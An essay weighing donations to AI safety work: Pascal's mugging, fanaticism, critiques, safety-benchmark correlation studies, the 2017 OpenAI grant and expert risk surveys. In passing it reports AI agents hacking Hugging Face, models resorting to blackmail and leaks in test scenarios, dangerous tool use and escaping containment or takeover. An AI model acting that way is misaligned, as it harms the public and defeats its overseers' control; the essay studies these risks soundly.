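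Karnofsky's essay also includes an argument about incentives that doesn't depend on the formula. If donors simply fund whichever charity has the highest estimate, charities do best by announcing the most ambitious goal they can think of and saying little about their operations, since details could only lower the estimate.

Toby Ord, a philosopher who co-founded the donors' group Giving What We Can, agreed in a comment that estimates need adjusting. For example, a person who scores 150 on one IQ test will probably score lower on the next. But he thought this adjustment corrected how people calculate expected value and had no bearing on whether they should maximise it. He also thought a normal distribution was the wrong shape for cases like the mugger's.

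### What changes with a heavy-tailed prior

The shape of the prior matters a great deal. With a normal prior of mean 1 and standard deviation 1, the chance that a charity really achieves 10 or more is about 1 in 9 quintillion, so a donor who starts with this prior has effectively ruled out exceptional charities before looking at any.

Kaas (2013), in *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, argues that nobody has good grounds for such confidence. MIRI paid for the essay and had an obvious interest in its conclusion, but the objection is strong. Kaas cites Carl Shulman's observation that vaccination in poor countries appears to save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical spending in rich ones. Under a normal prior, a gap that large should almost never occur.

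Kaas tries a prior with a heavier tail, in which extreme values are rare but realistic. In his example, the chance that a charity achieves more than *X* is proportional to 1/*X*^1.5, so charities 100 times as good are 1,000 times as rare. The last column below shows the results of applying such a prior, scaled to have the same mean of 1, to the two estimates already discussed and one in between.

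| Estimate | Error | Best guess with normal prior | Best guess with heavy-tailed prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 5.5 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 1.1 | 974 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.001 | 1.007 |

In the middle row, a donor with the normal prior dismisses a fairly precise estimate, while a donor with the heavy-tailed prior takes it almost at face value. In the last row, the donor dismisses the estimate even with the heavy-tailed prior. The error there is so large that someone is only about 1.6 times as likely to arrive at an estimate of 1,000 for a charity that achieves 1,000 as for one that achieves nothing, so the estimate contains hardly any information. Karnofsky's conclusion therefore holds for pure guesses, whichever prior the donor uses.

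Estimates for AI safety don't clearly belong in any row. They come from multiplying uncertain numbers, so they are more likely to be off by a factor of 100 in either direction than by a fixed amount.

Kaas supposes that the best aid charities save 1,000 lives per $1 million and that existential risk work might save 100,000, but his prior is that only one charity in a million does that well. To match the aid charities, the risky option needs a 1% chance of being that good. Reaching 1% from that prior takes evidence about 10,000 times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. He points out that people overcome longer odds when they recognise an acquaintance in a foreign country. However, people who judge AI safety organisations have had nothing like the lifetime of practice and prompt correction that people get in recognising faces.

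A prior's tail can also be too heavy. If the probability of achieving at least *X* falls more slowly than *X* rises, the expected value of an unexamined charity is infinite, and expected value again favours giving the mugger the wallet. Karnofsky regards avoiding this result as the crucial test of a prior, and Kaas's example passes it.

Still, a small probability does not by itself discredit an estimate. An asteroid like the one associated with the end of the dinosaurs strikes roughly once every hundred million years, a chance of about 1 in a million per century. Kaas estimates that astronomers spent around $100 million to rule out an imminent impact of that size, or roughly $10,000 per present life saved in expectation. The chance was tiny, but people had physical evidence of how often such impacts happen and telescopes that could find the asteroids, while the mugger's victim has only the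 mugger's word.

### The dispute over fanaticism

Suppose a donor has somehow found the right probability and it is tiny. The gamble still has the higher expected value if the prize is large enough, but philosophers disagree about whether the donor should accept it.

*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) describes a donor with $2,000. The donor can give it to a malaria charity, which will certainly save one life, or to speculative research that could, if the universe has the right structure, allow infinitely many blissful lives in the distant future. The probability that the donation to research makes the difference might be 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. Expected value theory favours the research, and would even if the charity could save a billion people.

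Fanaticism, the general view behind this verdict, is that for any sure good and any probability above zero, some prize is large enough that a chance of winning it at that probability is better than the sure good. Wilkinson finds the view counterintuitive but defends it. He distrusts intuitions about small probabilities, citing evidence that jurors convict as readily on fingerprints with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as on those with a rate of 1 in a million. He also thinks every way of avoiding fanaticism is worse than accepting it.

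His simplest argument starts with a choice between saving one life for certain and taking a 99.9% chance of saving a vastly larger number. The gamble seems better. If the probability then falls by a thousandth of its value and the number of lives again grows enormously, the new gamble seems better than the last. After about 27,600 such steps, the probability is down to 1 in a trillion. If each gamble is better than the one before, the last must be better than saving one life for certain.

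Someone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a step in the argument. They can say that at some point no increase in the prize makes up for a slightly lower probability of winning it. Or they can deny transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas argue in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (2021) that any theory of how to value risky options must have one of three unattractive features. On a reckless theory, it is better to give up any sure good for a chance, however tiny, of a large enough one. On a timid theory, it is sometimes acceptable to pass up a gain of any size to avoid a tiny extra risk. The remaining theories violate transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Fanatics accept recklessness, and most of their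 opponents accept timidity.

The philosopher Bradley Monton defends a form of timidity in which people ignore probabilities below a certain threshold, which lets them refuse the mugger. His opponents deny that any probability is small enough to count for nothing. If the threshold is 1 in a million, a prize with a probability just above it counts in full and one just below it counts for nothing, although the two prizes are almost equally likely.

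Other opponents of fanaticism count even tiny probabilities but put a ceiling on how much total value can matter, so that each further happy life adds less than the last. Wilkinson objects that what a new life adds would then depend on how much value the world already contains, so a donor choosing between fighting malaria and funding research might first have to find out how well people lived in ancient Egypt. Defenders of a ceiling have to reject his premise that lives nobody can affect should make no difference to the choice.

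Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* replies that some of the arguments for fanaticism work only against the less plausible moderate views, and that others are just as much a problem for fanatics. A summary of Christian Tarsney's *Against Anti-Fanaticism* describes a middle position, in which reason may not settle how a sure good compares with a tiny chance of a huge one, and so need not require either choice. No position has won general agreement, and a donor who refuses to be a fanatic can find support among respected philosophers.

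Whether the refusal matters in practice depends on the threshold. Thorstad lists three: 1 in 100,000 from the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century mathematician; 1 in a million from Émile Borel, a pioneer of probability theory; and 5 in 10 quadrillion from Monton. Greaves and MacAskill's cautious inputs imply that $1 billion has a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing an AI catastrophe. If the risk is 5% and $1 billion removes 1% of it, the chance is 1 in 2,000. Assuming that smaller gifts have proportionally smaller chances, these are the smallest gifts that would reach each threshold:

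| Whose threshold | If $1bn has a 1 in 100,000 chance | If $1bn has a 1 in 2,000 chance |
|---|---|---|
| Condorcet | $1 billion | $20 million |
| Borel | $100 million | $2 million |
| Monton | 5 cents | A tenth of a cent |

A small donor's gift therefore passes Monton's test easily but falls far short of the other two thresholds. But as the table shows, these stricter thresholds treat the same total differently depending on how many people give it. A million people who each give $1,000 would all have to ignore their own contribution, although one person giving the same $1 billion would not. The same problem arises with everyday precautions. Greaves and MacAskill note that driving 500 miles carries about a 1 in a million risk of death. A driver who applied Borel's rule to each trip separately could go without a seat belt on every shorter trip for the rest of her life.

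### A large risk and a small effect

The main reply to the charge of mugging is that the chance of catastrophe is not tiny. Many people who fund AI safety believe it is several per cent or more, which is higher than many of the risks people insure against. Yudkowsky says he coined "Pascal's mugging" to illustrate a fallacy, and he agrees that people who work on existential risk should not argue from low probabilities of large impacts. One of his reasons is that someone whose argument works at any probability has stopped caring what the world is like.

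Karnofsky's objection was also narrower than some readers assumed. In the 2012 post he described reducing the risk of global catastrophe as a relatively promising cause, but he rejected the idea that the size of the stakes could replace a case for the particular organisation.

Still, the reply answers only half of the complaint, because a single donor can change only a tiny part of the risk. If the chance of catastrophe is 5% and $1 billion removes 1% of it, a $1,000 gift lowers the risk by 1 in 2 billion. That is 20 times the reduction needed to match a charity that saves a life for $5,000, but the gift will almost certainly make no difference to whether humanity survives. Someone can also be right that the danger is 5% even if the money removes far too little of it to justify giving, or even increases it.

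Kaas answers that tiny individual effects are normal whenever many people try to influence one large event, as in political campaigns and medical research. Voting works the same way. If, to use invented numbers, one vote had a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding a national election, and the better government were worth $100 to each of 300 million people, the vote would be worth $3,000 to the country on average. Few people would call the voter a victim of Pascal's mugging, even though the vote will almost certainly change nothing.

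The comparison works if the collective effort has a fair chance of success. Suppose that donors spend $10 billion on AI safety over some years and that each billion removes 1% of a 5% risk. Ignoring diminishing returns, together they lower the risk by half a percentage point, a 1 in 200 chance of preventing a catastrophe. That is an ordinary long shot, and each donor contributes to it. Kaas proposes a similar test, in which the reasoning becomes suspect if supporters think the whole enterprise is almost certainly irrelevant and fund it just in case. By that test, the supporters whom Karnofsky quoted in 2012 were falling for Pascal's mugging, at least in that argument, but a donor with reasons to think that the field as a whole can achieve something is not.

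But voters know much that donors to AI safety don't. Officials count the votes, everyone knows what margin wins, and past elections give some basis for estimating the chance of a tie. Most medical research projects lead nowhere, but trials eventually identify the treatments that work. Nobody knows how much AI safety work is enough, or whether a given piece of it helps.

The comparison with voting is weakest when it is unclear whether a donation would help or harm. A vote for a candidate can't make that candidate less likely to win, although the voter may have misjudged who would govern better. A donor to AI safety can make a similar misjudgment, because a successful research project might make dangerous AI easier to build. But the donation might also weaken the cause itself, for example by paying for a campaign that turns officials against it.

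Suppose a gift either lowers the risk by a certain amount or raises it by the same amount, and the donor has a 60% chance of having picked a helpful project. The expected benefit is then a fifth of what it would be if the donor were certain the project would help (0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2). If the chance is 50%, the expected benefit is zero, however large the danger is.

For a donor who counts only people alive today, the confidence required depends heavily on what the money can do. With a 5% risk, and a charity that saves a life for $5,000 as the alternative:

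- If $1 billion can remove 1% of the risk, the donor needs to be at least 52.5% confident that the gift helps.
- If it can remove only 0.1%, the donor needs to be at least 75% confident.
- If it can remove only 0.01%, even certainty is not enough.

These standards are demanding in the second and third cases, but evidence about a project could meet or fail to meet them.

Counting future generations lowers the confidence a donor needs so far that the threshold stops being useful. With 10¹⁴ future lives at stake and Greaves and MacAskill's other inputs, a donor should prefer AI safety to bed nets if they are just over 50.0125% confident that the gift reduces the risk rather than increases it. At 49.9875%, the same gift does as much expected harm as the nets do good. No one can judge a charity precisely enough to distinguish these two figures, and with 10²⁴ lives the gap is billions of times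 narrower. Yudkowsky's original worry was about a reasoner whose every choice depends on tiny differences between probabilities that it cannot measure. A longtermist donor is in much the same position if they are confident that the danger is real but almost evenly divided on whether a project makes it better or worse.

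## The case that the money is better spent elsewhere or makes things worse

Not all objections to AI safety charities are about tiny probabilities. Some critics think the money would do more good if it went to people AI already harms or to ordinary regulation of a new technology. Others, including many who do fear extinction, think AI safety organisations have helped to build the systems they warn about. If they are right, some donations have done more harm than good.

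### Harms that are already happening

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the research institute DAIR, and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), they argue that the ideals behind much of the effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do almost any intellectual task, come from twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They think that tradition's racism and other prejudices are still widespread among people building AGI. In their view, the systems these people build harm marginalised groups and centralise power, while talk of "safety" helps them evade accountability.

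The claim about ancestry does little to settle a donor's question, since an idea with disreputable origins can still be true. The claim about accountability is harder to dismiss. Biased decisions and deepfake pornography have identifiable victims, who can sue a company or campaign for a law against what it does, but nobody can sue over an extinction that hasn't happened. An article in The Wire Science similarly argues that the people who profit from AI give up far less by drawing attention to a hypothetical threat than by dealing with the harm their products do now. According to the same article, there was no obvious path from the AI of its day to a system that could get around people's efforts to contain it. That claim looks much weaker now that OpenAI's agents have hacked Hugging Face, in July 2026.

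Gebru and Torres also argue on engineering grounds that researchers should work on defined tasks for which they can develop safety protocols. A team that writes software to read chest X-rays can list the kinds of image the software will receive, test it on thousands of old scans and publish its error rate. Nobody can list the kinds of input that a system meant to do everything will receive.

A donor who agrees could fund narrow systems of this kind, or research like DAIR's. According to TIME, part of the institute's work examines the technology industry's dependence on badly paid, insecure workers, many of them in the Global South. The donor would also have a reason to oppose building AGI at all, which is close to PauseAI's position. But a preference for visible results doesn't necessarily favour work on present AI harms, because a campaign against biased software also has to compete with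 bed nets for donations.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

Many critics add that warnings about extinction distract from these harms. In 2023, the editors of *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes this line to dispute it.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such narratives have that effect in three online experiments with 10,800 people during 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 people in Britain, and the third had 4,800 Americans. In each experiment, one group read five headlines, with opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity, another read about its present harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style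 constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the manner of the *New York Times*. Depending on the experiment, participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely it was to happen within ten years and how large its impact would be.

Reading about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It did not consistently make them less concerned about present harms, which they still thought more likely than existential ones. One result in the second experiment did point towards distraction, as the extinction headlines lowered the rated impact of present harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. After a correction for the many hypotheses tested, this was not quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.051), and there was no significant effect in the larger third experiment.

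These results don't show what happens to donations. Hoes and Gilardi asked some participants about a petition for responsible AI development, but didn't give anyone money to divide between causes. A donor with only $1,000 can stay just as concerned about biased software and still have less to give to that cause after donating to reduce existential risk. Hoes and Gilardi also measured the effect of five headlines on members of the public, while the critics worry about years of news coverage and the priorities of legislators and foundations.

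Other causes have so far gained money too at Coefficient Giving, the largest funder. Judging by yearly totals, its grants outside AI safety rose from roughly $650 million in 2025 to roughly $1 billion in 2026. However, its main donors, Moskovitz and Tuna, have given the largest share to global health, according to Forbes India's *Change agents*, so the growth doesn't show that groups working on present AI harms received any more.

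Campaigners may have their own reasons to talk about nearer harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), some of whom work for organisations that campaign on AI, argue that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public action. They say that concern rises more when people hear about AI's effects on jobs, relationships and mental health.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for criticising AI hype, argue in the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that governments should treat AI much as they have treated other powerful inventions. In slides from a talk, Narayanan says AI's transformative effects will come "over decades". On this view, inventors may make quick progress, but companies and public bodies take a long time to reorganise their work around a new technology, which gives people time to notice problems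 and respond.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't dismiss the risk of catastrophe. They discuss accidents, arms races, misuse and misalignment (AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend), and recommend resilience as the main defence, meaning the ability to withstand and recover from harm whatever its source. For example, a hospital that keeps its software up to date is safer from both human criminals and rogue AI agents. They also want governments to make reducing uncertainty a leading policy goal. A donor who agreed might pay for cyber defence, disease surveillance or research that could settle disputed facts about AI.

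They also warn that drastic measures meant to keep superintelligent AI under control would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. For instance, if a government let only two or three licensed companies build powerful models, those companies would gain a great deal of power, and fewer outsiders could look for flaws.

A donor can accept most of this and still give to AI safety, because Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they think is the median outcome and do not put probabilities on the alternatives. Someone who shares their median forecast may still believe there is a 5% chance of catastrophe, and most of the calculations in favour of giving assume no more than that. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to them, adds that AI's effects can be gradual at first even if AI is unlike earlier inventions.

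Their policy argument is more robust. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 90% chance that AI is normal and a 10% chance that it isn't. A restriction that does harm if AI is normal must do more than nine times as much good if it isn't to be worthwhile, whereas resilience does some good in both cases. A restriction that could prevent extinction would easily do that much good, so the case for it depends largely on whether it would work.

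A donor can't simply combine this criticism with Gebru and Torres's. Narayanan recommends in his slides promoting the spread of AI, which many people worried about AI's present harms would resist. Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, also points out that the normal-technology argument is not an argument against laws on misinformation, deepfakes or job losses.

### Safety research that makes AI more capable

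A gift backfires most directly when it pays for research that makes dangerous systems easier to build or sell. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a well-known example. People compare a model's answers, and training rewards the kind they prefer. Researchers concerned about safety helped develop the method to get AI to do what people want, and companies later used it to turn raw language models into popular chatbots.

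Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tried to measure how far progress on safety tests is really progress in ability. Most of them worked at the Center for AI Safety, itself an AI safety organisation. They proceeded in three steps:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve tests of ability, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense.
2. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of these scores on which the models differed most. This single number captured about 71% of the variation, and they used it as each model's capability score.
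3. They ranked the models by capability and by their results on each safety benchmark, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. It is 1 if the order is the same, 0 if the rankings are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

Two benchmarks of how well models satisfy human preferences correlated highly with models' ability. The correlation was 0.79 for MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations that an AI model grades, and 0.62 for Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous models. The ability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another, so the preference benchmarks behaved much like further tests of ability. The amount of computing power used in training predicted the preference scores about as well as ability did. A company could therefore raise its "safety" score just by training a bigger model. Ren and colleagues call presenting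 such a gain as safety progress "safetywashing".

They found high correlations for many other safety benchmarks, but not all, and had trouble predicting which ones would be highly correlated. They also note that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good.

These results describe the models and tests of 2024, and the findings of later studies are more mixed. *PropensityBench* (2025) measured how readily models use dangerous tools, for example in biology or hacking, and found almost no relation between safety and general ability. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined four safety benchmarks for AI agents, using models released in 2024 and 2025. One of these benchmarks, R-Judge, asks a model to decide whether records of an agent's behaviour are unsafe, and its result depended on the scoring method.

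| Measure of safety | Measure of ability | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (Ren and colleagues) | Combined score on twelve tests | 0.79 |
| Chatbot Arena (Ren and colleagues) | Combined score on twelve tests | 0.62 |
| R-Judge, headline score (Wang and colleagues) | MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 0.76 |
| R-Judge, share of harmless records recognised (Wang and colleagues) | MMLU | 0.16 |
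| *PropensityBench* | Chatbot Arena rating | About 0.10 |
| Avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (Wang and colleagues) | Two knowledge tests combined | −0.44 |

The figures are not strictly comparable, because *PropensityBench* uses a different kind of correlation and each study tested different models. Wang and colleagues call their analysis exploratory. Still, the last row shows that more knowledgeable models tended to behave worse, which is worrying. Chatbot Arena appears in the first two columns because Ren and colleagues examined it as a benchmark of alignment, while *PropensityBench* uses it to measure ability.

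Some scores are misleading for other reasons. On R-Judge, a program that answered "unsafe" every time would get a headline score of 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues tested. In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 got perfect scores because filters blocked the test questions before they reached the models. Such filters are useful protection for the public, but these scores don't measure how the models would have behaved without them.

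A donor considering a technical project should therefore ask whether its method improves safety more than a better model would have anyway. Some methods seem to do this. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, reports that training aimed specifically at safety reduced agents' vulnerability substantially more than would be expected from a general increase in ability.

### Staff, endorsements and investors

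AI safety organisations also train people and give them contacts, and some of those people go to work for AI companies or start new ones. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, for example, advised Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) while they were researchers at OpenAI, and Amodei later co-founded Anthropic. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) announced that he was leaving the funder, where he had led a team studying the possible effects of advanced AI, to help design the character of Anthropic's Claude models.

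Whether such moves do harm depends on the work and on who would have done it otherwise. If an equally good engineer would have taken the job, the move changes little. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a training programme has 100 graduates. Seventy do safety work that lowers the risk by one unit each, and the other 30 make AI more powerful. If each of the 30 raises the risk by two units, the programme still lowers it by 10 units overall (70 − 60), but if each raises it by three, the programme raises it by 20 (90 − 70).

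Warnings about AI may also attract investors, because saying that AI might take over the world implies that it will be extremely powerful. Moskovitz both worries about AI and has invested in it. He joined Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021, when the company presented itself as focused on safety. Forbes India gives a later estimate of $500 million for the stake, which he and Tuna have moved into a nonprofit vehicle so that any large profit goes to philanthropy. But one investor who was already worried about AI is weak evidence that warnings attract capital in general, and the companies' sales now give investors plenty of other reasons to invest.

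### The 2017 grant to OpenAI

All three mechanisms come up in arguments about Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI, announced in March 2017. Open Philanthropy recommended giving OpenAI, then a nonprofit, $10 million a year for three years. OpenAI had asked about funding for safety research, but Open Philanthropy proposed general support, which OpenAI could spend on any of its work. Most of that work was research to advance the state of the art in AI.

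In return, Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work jointly with another director. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017) says that the case for the grant "hinges on" this partnership. It gives several reasons:

- OpenAI and DeepMind seemed to be the leading organisations trying to build transformative AI, and safety researchers would need such places to work in.
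- If transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than groups that worked only on reducing risk.
- A close relationship would help Open Philanthropy to understand the field and react to whatever happened.
- Open Philanthropy was willing to invest a lot for "a relatively small chance of very large impact".

The page also disclosed that Amodei and Christiano lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

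Critics objected immediately. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, wrote that the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He argued that OpenAI benefited mainly from the endorsement of a funder known for its concern about AI risk.

Early in 2018, OpenAI listed Karnofsky as one of four directors. He left the board in 2021, citing a potential conflict of interest because Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, had co-founded Anthropic. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the same year. She was among the directors who dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but he returned within days and she left the board. OpenAI had by then created a for-profit subsidiary, and in 2025 it became a public benefit corporation in which the original nonprofit holds 26%, according to Observer's *Bret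 Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026).

Holden Karnofsky, one of the people behind the grant, still defended it years later in a Dwarkesh Podcast interview, *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*. He accepted that faster progress leaves less time to prepare, but said it was "highly debatable" whether OpenAI had been bad for the world. He thought a different company in its place would probably have cared less about these risks, and that much of the grant's purpose was to take part in early decisions.

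Moskovitz, whose fortune paid for the grant, wrote that OpenAI would certainly have started without it and would probably have raised its next funding round sooner. He was "quite skeptical" that the grant had sped up AI. On the board seat, he said that Karnofsky had encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance, but that legal constraints might limit what anyone could disclose.

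A commenter who disagreed with him compared AI research to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing a winning ball. On those figures, $30 million buys a 26% chance of at least one winner, although the grant adds less if OpenAI could have found the money elsewhere. Moskovitz rejected the analogy. While on the board of another AI laboratory, he had seen it raise money by reaching smaller milestones, and he noted that OpenAI's first backers had promised up to $1 billion.

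His account of the money is plausible, but the benefits of the board seat are much harder to check. The favourable evidence comes mainly from people who made or paid for the grant, and they can't share all of it. Well-informed people still disagree about whether the grant raised or lowered the risk. Open Philanthropy also had a board seat, technical advisers and regular contact with OpenAI's leaders, none of which an ordinary donor has.

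### What defenders of safety funding reply

People who work on safety inside AI companies argue that someone will build these systems anyway, and that it's better if some of the builders understand the danger. Christiano (2026) makes this case in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*. He sees a meaningful risk that people irreversibly lose control of AI in the very near term, and he doesn't think OpenAI or the rest of the industry is on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He joined OpenAI's nonprofit board in September 2026 because he thinks the company could lower the risk significantly if it responds well.

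This resembles the reasoning behind the 2017 grant and has the same weakness, because executives can overrule or outlast their safety staff. In 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on the control of superintelligent AI. A commenter in *What did AI safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?* objected that the computing power used to train AI was growing about 4.2-fold a year. At that rate, a fifth of OpenAI's computing power in 2023 would be about 0.06% of what it would have in 2027. OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024. Christiano himself says the world should judge AI companies by behaviour that outsiders can verify.

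A better reply to the charge that safety research helps companies is that a method for preventing harm often works only if developers use it. Any method good enough to use will probably also make the product a little more attractive. It reduces the danger overall only if it lowers it by more than the extra sales and faster development raise it. Nobody has measured this balance well, even for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers have used for years.

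The strongest reply is that donors can choose work that companies have little reason to do, such as Redwood's help in investigating the Hugging Face attack. A company might pay for its own investigation, but the public has less reason to trust one that the company controls. Industry money for safety groups is a problem for the same reason. Companies are also unlikely to fund lawyers who draft rules to bind them. But a donor who pays to make chatbots follow instructions more reliably is mostly paying for something customers already want.

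### Which organisations the objections reach

None of these objections applies equally to every AI safety organisation, and some organisations are largely untouched by one and badly exposed to another.

| Kind of organisation | Better spent on present harms? | Wrong if AI is a normal technology? | Could it raise the risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research | Yes, if it helps only with future systems | Partly | Yes, if the method also makes AI more capable |
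| Model testing | Partly, since some tests find flaws that already hurt people | Mostly no, because testing reduces uncertainty | Somewhat, if good results reassure people too much |
| Policy research and lobbying | Depends on the law proposed | Yes for drastic restrictions, no for resilience | Mainly through badly designed laws |
| Campaigns for a halt | Yes, if they talk only about extinction | Yes | Little through research or staff, more through publicity |
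| Training | Depends on what graduates do | Partly | Yes, if many graduates speed up AI development |

The most useful evidence therefore depends on the organisation. A research group should be able to say what its methods would do for a company that cared only about profit, and whether it would withhold a result that made AI more dangerous. A training programme can publish where people who graduated three or four years ago now work, and what those at AI companies do there.

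## How likely the catastrophe is, and how far the estimates can be trusted

The calculations in favour of giving used probabilities between 0.1% and 10% for an AI catastrophe. Nobody can work out the probability from past frequencies, as insurers do for house fires, because no such catastrophe has happened. Researchers have instead asked people to estimate it, and the answers range from about 0.1% to 80%.

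### Surveys of AI researchers

The most widely quoted figures come from AI Impacts, a research group that surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the 2023 round, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), it emailed about 20,000 people who had published at five leading conferences or in one leading journal, and 2,778 replied. It asked how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The question had three versions, one limited to the next hundred years, and each respondent saw one at random. According to AI Impacts' methods *FAQ*, the median (the middle answer) was 5% or 10%, depending on the version.

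AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. It wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies and kept 1,580, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. The median answer to the general version had doubled in a year, from 5% to 10%. The mean was higher, at 18.3%, because some respondents gave very high figures. Across all three versions, 51% of the researchers gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

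At the other end, a quarter of them put the risk at 1% or less. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, an essay sponsored by an AI company, the commentator Hanania argues that outsiders can usually trust experts when they agree, but that these experts don't agree on anything.

The survey question covers both human extinction and futures in which people survive but permanently lose power. People who quote the result sometimes mention only extinction, as Aaron Scher of MIRI did when he said in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) that the median view was "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". A donor who wants to know how many living people a gift might save needs the chance of extinction alone. That can't be higher than the survey's figure, but the survey doesn't show how much lower it is.

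### Specialists and superforecasters

Debate and prizes might produce better answers than a questionnaire. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The tournament brought together 89 specialists in various risks and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions about the near future. They worked in teams and competed for money. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the organisers expected the specialists' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill to produce shared estimates, but the two groups didn't agree.

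Longterm Wiki, a reference site with machine-written summaries, gives the median estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 as 3% for the specialists and 0.38% for the superforecasters, a gap of about eight times. The gap was far wider among 22 people whom the Forecasting Research Institute later brought together because they disagreed about AI. The worried group, all specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

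Some of the tournament's shorter-term questions now have answers, so it is possible to check who did better. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 of 172 questions. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters had underestimated it more. The table shows the probability that each group had given to what actually happened:

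| Result | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The specialists' greater accuracy on AI progress doesn't show that they are probably right about extinction too, because they were less accurate than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the specialists $3.50. The specialists had expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which helped their accuracy on AI but hurt it on hydrogen.

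Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. The institute also found almost no correlation between people's accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk.

Still, the surprise about AI progress should matter to anyone who thought extinction unlikely because they expected AI to improve slowly. How much it should matter depends on how closely the danger is tied to the pace of progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* has estimates of this from a panel it surveyed between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The panel considered a catastrophe, caused by AI, in which more than 10% of the world's people die within five years. The experts' median answers were:

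| Progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant to human workers | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These figures suggest that much of the disagreement about danger is a disagreement about how capable AI will soon be. The experts thought AI would account for about two-thirds of the total risk of such a catastrophe this century if progress is rapid, and roughly 30% if it is slow. The figures don't measure the risk of extinction, which would require more than nine times as many deaths as the panel's threshold, and they exclude a takeover in which most people survive.

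### Why the numbers are weak evidence

Small changes to a question can change the answers a lot. In the December 2024 survey, the researchers' middle estimate was that machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked instead when all occupations could be automated, the date was 2098. It isn't clear why the answers are 56 years apart, since a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. Answers about risk varied less, but in 2023 the share of researchers who gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction still ranged from 38% to 51% depending on the wording.

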